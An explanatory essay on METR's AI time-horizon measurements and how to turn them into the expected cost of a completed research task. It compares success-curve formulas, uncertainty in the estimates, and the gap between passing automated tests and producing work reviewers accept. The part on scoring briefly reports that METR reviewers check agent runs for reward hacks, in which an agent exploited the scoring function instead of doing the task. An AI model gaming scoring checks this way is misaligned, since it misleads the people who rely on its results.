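# From AI time horizons to the expected cost of a completed research task

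## What a time horizon measures and what a cost estimate must add

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled human two hours. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and had estimated it for 33 models by the end of that year.

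An employer needs to know the average cost of one correctly finished task. A time horizon helps with only one part of that calculation, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an AI agent has a time horizon of ten hours, and a researcher costs $150 an hour. Multiplying the two gives $1,500, but this overstates the value of each run. Half of the attempts at a ten-hour task fail, somebody has to find out which ones, and some failures look like successes.

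### From timed tasks to a success curve

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the test suite, contains 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. Each task comes with a scoring function, a program that marks the answer as a success or a failure. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task, because each repair exposes the next fault.

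METR then hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on the tasks. It asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failed attempts and defines the task length, t, as the geometric mean of the successful times (the n-th root of the product of n times), which is less sensitive to one very slow worker than an ordinary average is. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this procedure gave no valid time for 29% of the tasks, so METR uses an expert's value for those instead.

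An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators run each agent six independent times per task, with limits on time and on tokens, the units of text in which providers measure and bill a model's work. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, where the agent got points by exploiting the scoring function instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.

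The last step is a logistic regression, which METR fits separately for each agent. Write p(t) for the probability that one attempt succeeds at a task of length t. The model is

ln[ p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ] = α − β · log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α represents the agent's capability, and β is the amount by which each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, 79 families in all, so METR gives tasks in large families less weight in the fit.

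Both horizons follow from the formula. At 50% the odds are one to one and their natural logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β. At 80% the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is h · 2^(−1.386/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

The 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart, as they were for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was therefore shorter by a factor of about 5.5. That ratio implies a β of roughly 0.56, so each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%.

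The logistic form is a modelling choice, and other shapes fit parts of the data better. The curve is also an average over tasks of a given length, including some that an agent always solves and some that it never solves. METR publishes no horizon for 99% reliability, although many buyers would want one. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

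### Two common misreadings

METR's time horizons measure task difficulty in human time, so a 10-hour horizon does not tell us how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a human would revise it repeatedly, and partly because they have fewer things to look up. METR does not report exact running times because these vary with the provider and the set-up. The agent's cost depends on the tokens and computing time it uses, so it cannot be calculated from the ten hours or any fixed fraction of them.

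A 50% horizon of 10 hours does not mean that AI can replace someone who works ten hours a day. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI systems can displace, and METR itself rejects the inference. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and horizons differ greatly between fields. The human times also come from people who were new to the task and its background. In one respect the comparison with a worker understates AI, because a horizon describes which tasks AI can do but not how many it completes in a day, and a company can run a hundred agents on a hundred tasks at once.

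AI time horizons may be much longer on test tasks than on company work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The inferred horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even if the conversion overstated them tenfold, they would still be three to four times the internal figures.

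### Current horizons and their uncertainty

Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times; the rest rely on estimates. The change of tasks alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the figures for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

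| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's January release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and does not take the 12 hours literally. The top of the interval is a little over three times the bottom for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. The interval is wider for Opus 4.6 because METR has too few tasks that the model fails. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks METR expected to take a human more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. According to the newsletter Understanding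 AI, METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot, and has trouble setting an upper limit without enough of the second kind. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

METR responded with a new set of tasks in an update published on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The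 Information for the results that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is best read as an order of magnitude because, according to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between two estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, which gave 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019, METR found a slower doubling, every 196 days. If horizons double every 110 days, they grow tenfold in a year, so a cost estimate based on a particular horizon goes out of date within months.

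A cost estimate depends more on the level of the time horizon than on its growth, and the level is less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a nominal 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23. This uncertainty is tolerable for forecasters who care mainly about growth, but not for someone deciding whether to give an agent a ten-hour task, because the probability of success on that task depends directly on the level of the horizon.

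### What the horizon leaves out

Suppose nevertheless that the curve is exactly right. A cost estimate still needs four things that a horizon does not contain.

A cost estimate must first add the price of an attempt. METR limits the tokens an agent may use but checks that the limit was high enough, and the time horizon depends only on whether the agent succeeded. Two agents with the same success rates would have the same horizon even if one cost $45 per attempt and the other $1,500.

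A cost estimate must also account for what happens after a failure. METR scores a failed run as zero and moves on to the next run. An employer who still needs the result has to pay for another attempt or for a human to do the work, and the total cost depends on which option they choose.

A cost estimate must also include the cost of detecting failed runs. METR's scoring functions do this automatically, at almost no cost per run once written, but few research tasks come with such a program. Even METR has several people review the runs that its software and staff flag as possible reward hacks, so a benchmark designed for automatic scoring still needs skilled labor to judge some results.

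Finally, some errors pass the check. A wrong result that a team accepts can cost far more than the attempt that produced it, for instance when later experiments build on it.

The table gives each of these quantities a symbol and sets up a running example, which the right-hand column applies to a task of exactly ten hours. The example assumes a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a researcher who costs $150 an hour, an attempt at 3% of human cost, and a check at 10% of human cost. The results calculated from these assumptions are illustrative and are not findings of METR or any other source.

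| Term | Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | t | time a skilled human takes to do the task | 10 hours |
| Success curve | p(t) | probability that one AI attempt succeeds at a task of length t | 50% |
| 50% horizon | h | task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% horizon | – | task length at which the fitted curve crosses 80% | about 1.8 hours, at GPT-5's ratio |
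| Human cost | H | hourly wage times task length | $1,500 |
| Attempt cost | a | inference (running the model) and experiment compute for one AI attempt, successful or not | $45 |
| Cost ratio | a/H | attempt cost as a share of human cost | 3% |
| Checking cost | v | cost of deciding whether one attempt succeeded | $150 |
| Checking share | v/H | checking cost as a share of human cost | 10% |
| False acceptance rate | f | probability that a failed attempt passes the check | no fixed value |
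| Damage | D | what an accepted error costs on top of redoing the task | no fixed value |

Ten hours is a cautious choice for late 2026. It lies inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and below METR's 16-hour limit, and it is a quarter of the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The attempt and checking costs are held at the same percentages of the human cost for tasks of every length, so a one-hour task has a human cost of $150, an attempt cost of $4.50 and a checking cost of $15. Real costs may not scale proportionally. The human cost is also approximate. METR's times leave out the hours that people spent on failed attempts, which makes human work look cheaper than it is, but they also come from people without prior context, which makes it look more expensive.

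A cost estimate should give the expected cost per completed task, which is the average total spent on attempts, checks, fallback and damage for each task finished correctly. Fallback means giving the task to a human after a set number of failed attempts. The expected cost determines the break-even success rate, the lowest success probability at which handing a task to AI is cheaper than having a human do it. Two more terms help compare AI with staff. The effective labor rate is how many human hours' worth of finished work AI produces per dollar, or per hour of human attention. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that yields as much finished research as one human researcher in the same period.

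The time horizon alone doesn't determine whether using an agent saves money. Suppose the agent gets one attempt at the ten-hour task, and a human takes over if it fails. Assume for now that the check catches every failure and that the human always finishes the job. The attempt and its check cost $195. The agent fails half the time, so the human's $1,500 adds $750 on average. The expected cost is therefore $945, or 63% of what the human alone would cost. If the attempt cost $1,500 instead of $45, the horizon would still be 10 hours and the success rate 50%, but the expected cost would be $2,400. The employer would then save money by giving the task to the human at the start.

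## How success falls as tasks get longer

The expected cost of $945 in the running example holds only for ten-hour tasks, where the agent succeeds half the time. To estimate the cost of two-hour or forty-hour tasks, a research team needs to know how the agent's success rate changes with task length. Researchers have fitted three simple formulas to METR's data. All three predict a 50% success rate for tasks of length h, the 50% horizon, but their predictions differ for tasks much shorter or much longer than h.

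### Three formulas for the success curve

METR's logistic regression lowers the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, β, each time task length doubles. In terms of h, the same curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b = β / ln 2

Since α = β · log₂ h, the log-odds of success at length t are −β · log₂(t/h). In natural logarithms, this is −b · ln(t/h). The odds of success are therefore (t/h)^(−b), and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

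The idea behind the curve comes from item response theory, a statistical approach to analyzing exams. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. METR puts an AI agent in the student's place and measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's software and research tasks. This slope is in natural log-odds per doubling of task length, because the article equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling, and e^0.25 is 1.28. A typical value of b is therefore 0.6/0.693, or about 0.87, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%. Anyone who copies a β from METR should check its units, because they vary between publications.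 METR (2026), a note by Alexander Barry on modelling assumptions, uses natural logarithms for the same curve, so its β equals b.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve with no slope to estimate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed it from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail:

p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

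The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that it stays constant for each minute of human working time, as it does for a radioactive atom, which makes h the agent's half-life. The reasoning is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of completing an hour of work is the same whether it is described as one task or as six ten-minute pieces.

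Gus Hamilton, another analyst of METR's data, allowed the hazard rate to change. In January 2026 he fitted the Weibull distribution, the standard next step in survival analysis:

p(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)^k)

With k = 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. With k below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early stages is less likely to fail later. With k above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out. Hamilton's estimates of k were about 0.6 to 0.9 for frontier agents and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had much longer horizons than older ones but similar values of k.

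The next table applies the formulas to the running example. The percentages are calculated, not measured. The last column shows how an agent with the same 50% horizon but the human k would do.

| Task length | In the example | Logistic, b = 0.87 | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 h | 2 hours | 80% | 87% | 77% | 68% |
| 1 h | 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
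| 4 h | 40 hours | 23% | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 h | 80 hours | 14% | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 16 h | 160 hours | 8% | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

For a two-hour task, the choice of formula changes the agent's success rate by at most ten percentage points. For a 160-hour task, about a working month, the logistic gives one success in 12 attempts and the constant hazard gives one in about 65,000. Raising k to 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for frontier agents, lowers the Weibull success rate for the forty-hour task from 20% to 9%.

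For tasks about as long as the horizon, an error in h matters more than the choice of formula. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human times could shift the horizon by a factor of 2.3. If a 10-hour horizon were wrong by that much, the logistic success rate on a ten-hour task could be as low as 33% or as high as 67%. Two other corrections to the human times have opposite effects. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, while METR estimated that removing random noise from the task lengths could lower Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%.

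### The 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon

Each formula determines the ratio t/h of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. For the logistic, t/h = 4^(−1/b), which is 0.20 at b = 0.87. For the constant hazard, t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. This is close to one third because an agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three equal periods has a 51% chance of getting through all three. For the Weibull, t/h = 0.32^(1/k), which is 0.15 at k = 0.6. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.0 hours under the logistic, 3.2 hours under the constant hazard and 1.5 hours under the Weibull. The 1.8 hours given earlier for the running example came from GPT-5's ratio instead of METR's average slope.

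| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are METR's, as quoted by Ord, and the GPT-5 figures are those tdko quoted in August 2025. Both pairs are out of date and are useful here only for their ratio. The Opus 4.6 figures come from METR's March 2026 analysis. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

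All of these shares are below the 0.32 that a constant hazard would give. This is weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted logistic curve, so the share depends only on that curve's slope. In a note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that an agent can get a lower 80% horizon by improving at the long tasks it usually fails, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve, which then crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

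Barry's note for METR gives an example of the same problem. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The logistic gives very short tasks a success rate close to 100%, so it can only fit a few failures on trivial tasks by making the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

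Noise in the human times also flattens the curve. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four. When Barry simulated extra noise and extrapolated back to zero noise, the logistic horizons for Opus 4.6 became 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a share of 0.17. The Weibull gave 0.18, and a logistic with one slope for all models gave 0.19. The extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that the low share of 0.10 for Opus 4.6 is due more to the measurement than to the model, and that 0.2 is a reasonable rule of thumb.

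### Ord's change of mind

Ord had offered the constant hazard as a starting assumption and had asked for a formal comparison with other curves. His 2025 paper already included human results that didn't fit it. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time at 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 gives 22%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at recovering from earlier mistakes, or that the human curve might mix people of different ability.

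In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard for AI agents too. He was convinced because the Weibull shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin each time. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because the Weibull includes the constant hazard as a special case and so can never fit worse. Compared with his earlier estimates, agents should do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

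The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same tasks and some peculiarity of METR's suite could push every estimate of k below 1. The estimates for single models are also noisy. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, since its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for the other AI agents, and Ord wrote that this puzzled him.

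The constant-hazard model has fitted a different set of tasks fairly well. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems from a website of computational maths puzzles. They measured task length by the five fastest human solutions, sorted the problems into six groups by length, and fitted an exponential curve to the average success rates of each of 22 model configurations. The median R², the share of variation the curve explains, was 0.92. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it was 0.994, and the fitted half-life of 4.1 hours was close to the 4.3-hour horizon from a logistic fit. For GPT-5.1, however, R² was 0.47.

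There are only six points, and Holmes and Schmitt had to leave out groups in which a model solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm. This removes part of the curve for long tasks, where the formulas differ most. They also doubt that the good fit confirms Ord's model of a task as a chain of subtasks. Solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical shortcut, and little work remains after that in which to make a mistake.

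### Choosing between the logistic and the Weibull

The constant hazard is no longer favored for METR's tasks, which leaves the Weibull and logistic curves, each with two parameters. Hamilton found that, by a standard criterion for goodness of fit, the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. The logistic fitted slightly better in an analysis of all the models together.

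In METR's comparison, Barry tested each curve's predictions by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. A logistic with the same slope for every model predicted best. The ordinary logistic, the Weibull and a flexible local regression were close behind and about equally good. The better predictions from a common slope suggest that most of the apparent differences in slope between models are noise, which is a reason to use one average b instead of the slope fitted to the particular agent an employer is buying.

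The running example therefore uses the logistic with b = 0.87, and the Weibull with k = 0.6 as a check on long tasks. Across the reasonable alternatives Barry tried, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other models' horizons varied less because they lie further from the end of METR's task range.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

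The two curves give similar success rates for tasks near the horizon but differ for very short ones. For tasks much shorter than h, the failure rate is roughly (t/h)^b under the logistic and roughly 0.69 · (t/h)^k under the Weibull. Halving the length of such a task cuts the failure rate by about 45% under the logistic and 34% under the Weibull. Reducing the failure rate from 20% to 1% takes a little over five halvings under the logistic and about seven and a half under the Weibull.

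In the running example, the 99% horizon would be almost nine minutes with a constant hazard, about three minutes on the logistic curve, and about half a minute on the Weibull. The Weibull's 99% horizon is about a sixth of the logistic's with the average values used here, but Ord reports that it is a twentieth in Hamilton's own fits. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

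More runs on the existing tasks would not be enough to measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, and its whole suite has 228. Even with 300 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 99% that attempted each task once would fail only three on average. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them had a broken scoring program, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's fitted 99% horizon would be zero.

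Agents may also have a small failure rate that remains however short the task is. In one of his variants, Barry multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, so that an agent fails one trivial task in 200. He based the figure loosely on research into human slips, which puts the failure rate on trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100. In the running example, this change cuts the 99% horizon from about three minutes to less than a minute and a half. If agents failed one trivial task in 100, there would be no 99% horizon.

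### Where task length predicts little

All three formulas assume that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's log-odds formula with a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces. The spline could flatten but never reverse, and all 26 systems shared it. In a second version, an item-response model, they estimated a separate difficulty for each task from the results of all the systems, with human time and task family as predictors.

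The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On METR's suite, a task that takes a human 25 minutes is about as hard for an AI system as one that takes five minutes. A tenfold rise in the 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If an employer cuts 25-minute tasks into five-minute pieces, the success rate on each piece should exceed the rate on the whole task by less than the logistic implies.

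To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their models beat the logistic with a common slope, on average, on all 12 measures they used to score the predictions. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The three curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so the result does not undermine the logistic for an agent with a ten-hour horizon, at least within the range of METR's tasks.

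That range ended at 30 hours, so the rows for 40, 80 and 160 hours in the first table are extrapolations under every formula. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same line to continue for longer tasks, where the curve could flatten again or drop steeply.

Such bends may partly reflect the kind of task that is common at a given length, rather than length itself. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, notes a jump in success rates between tasks shorter and longer than one minute, and the short tasks came from a different collection.

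Outside METR's suite, success can depend much less on task length. In METR's comparison of domains, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR considers a time horizon meaningless on benchmarks where the slope is below 0.25 for most models. At a slope of 0.25, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 13 minutes. A team whose work differs from METR's tasks should estimate its own slope before using b = 0.87.

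### Different tasks, not different moments in a run

METR's data contain only the final result of each run, not when each agent failed. The points at two hours and ten hours on the success curve come from different tasks, and nobody observed how an agent was doing two hours into a ten-hour task. Ord and Hamilton describe the curve in terms of survival, but reading it as a hazard rate during a single run requires assuming that the first part of a long task is as difficult as a short task. Long tasks may instead be harder from the start. METR suspects this is true of the programming problems in the benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the hard questions seem to be harder in ways other than length.

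Repeated runs show how much the tasks differ. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the success rates of the fitted logistic.

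Such a mixture can produce a k below 1 even if the hazard rate never falls during any run, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2.5 hours. On ten-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% on average. On 20-hour tasks, the rates are 71% and 0.4%, or 36% on average. A single constant hazard rate that gave 45% at ten hours would give only 20% at 20 hours. The average falls more slowly because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. The hazard rate is constant for both kinds of task, but an analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

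Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible both with agents that recover from their mistakes and with agents that do not. Whether they recover makes no difference to the cost of a first attempt, because the employer needs only the average success rate at each task length. It matters after a failed attempt, because the failure is evidence that the agent may be unable to do the task. A second attempt at the same ten-hour task then has less than a 50% chance of success.

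## From passing a benchmark to producing acceptable research

The 50% in the running example is the chance that an agent's answer to a ten-hour task passes METR's scoring program, but a research team needs an answer that a colleague would use. The human cost, H, needs correcting too, because METR's times come from newcomers and leave out failed attempts. Some corrections make AI look worse and others make it look better.

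### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025 METR compared its usual automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work is fit for use. It gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects and ran the tests that the projects' developers had written for the same changes. The agent's code passed on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then read the code as maintainers do when deciding what goes into a project, and found none that could be merged as it stood. Working code often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. METR cites this gap as one reason why a long time horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs.

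Eighteen tasks and one model, now old, are a small sample. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced further work, using SWE-bench Verified, on how benchmark success carries over to real use. The tasks in that benchmark are reported problems in open-source projects, and an agent passes if its code change, or patch, passes the project's tests. In the study, which METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and said which they would merge. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

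METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% approval scored 50%. The figure of about half already includes this adjustment, so it suits a cost estimate in which H covers only the hours a person needs for a first version. A team that uses the lower, unadjusted rate would need to add to H the hours its own staff spend on revisions after review, or it would hold AI to a stricter standard than people.

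The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and later ones may write code that maintainers like better. But better models do not automatically remove one cause of the gap, which is that a test covers only the behavior its writer thought of. In research, an automated test can confirm that a new training method reaches a certain accuracy, but it will usually not detect that the older method it was compared with had a badly chosen setting.

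### The correction in the running example

If half of the passing results are acceptable, the success rate on a ten-hour task falls from 0.50 to 0.25. With one attempt, a check and a human fallback, the expected cost rises from $945 to $1,320, which is $195 for the attempt and check plus a 75% chance of paying a human $1,500. The saving falls from 37% of the human cost to 12%. This calculation assumes that the check catches every unacceptable result.

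The effect on other task lengths depends on how the acceptable share varies with length. If that share is one half at every length, the agent has no 50% horizon, because even on tasks it always passes, its results are acceptable only half the time. Alternatively, the stricter standard might act like lower ability and shift the whole logistic curve towards shorter tasks. A curve with the same slope, b = 0.87, and a 25% success rate at ten hours has a 50% horizon of 2.8 hours. The percentages below use these two assumptions.

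| Task length | Passes the scoring program | Acceptable, if half of passes are | Acceptable, if the horizon is 2.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 40% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI's internal figures help to choose between them. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. The running example's logistic curve predicts 74% for a three-hour task, but OpenAI's agents probably have a longer horizon than the one in the example. If their horizon is about 40 hours, as reported for GPT-6 Astra, the curve predicts 90%, and the observed 46% is about half of that.

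Assuming that an agent loses half of its results is too pessimistic for short tasks. Naam puts the 80% horizon inferred from benchmarks for the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. The internal 80% horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of these lengths cannot be losing half of its results on them.

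A logistic curve through OpenAI's two points, 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours, has a slope b of about 0.57 and gives 30% at ten hours, not far from the example's 25%. The comparison is rough, because the two points may come from different models and ten hours lies outside their range. The lower slope suggests that success falls more slowly with task length on real research than on METR's suite, though from a lower starting point.

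One objection Naam replies to concerns impossible tasks. Employees may give agents jobs that nobody could finish, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. Those failures lower the agent's success rate, but a human would have failed too, so they are a poor reason to prefer the human. METR's suite has fewer such tasks because METR removes those it finds to be faulty.

Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. A team that mostly monitors training runs and one that mostly writes inference code should use different success curves, even if their tasks take equally long.

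### Judging research

The evidence so far concerns work with a correct answer. Much of research consists of choosing what to study and deciding whether an argument holds, which no existing program can score. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes such tasks because they matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

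The evaluation-design results have still improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can reach this bar without being one that METR's staff would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so an employer cannot rely on a doubling time for them as it can for programming.

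*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, measures how well a model can judge which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were strongly confident that one proposal was better. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

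Guessing would give 50%, so Fable 5 covered a little over a third of the distance from guessing to human agreement. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on its score is about ten percentage points either way, so the low end is close to 50%. Even on pairs selected for confident answers, a second researcher would disagree almost a quarter of the time. Whether research counts as acceptable therefore depends partly on who reviews it. A team that measures its agents' acceptance rate with one reviewer may get a noticeably different rate with another, which would change its cost estimate.

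### Trials on real work

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A model can miss an overall standard and still do some tasks well, so the result does not imply a success rate of zero. But it shows that a high benchmark score is not enough to assume that a model's work will meet the standard expected of an employee.

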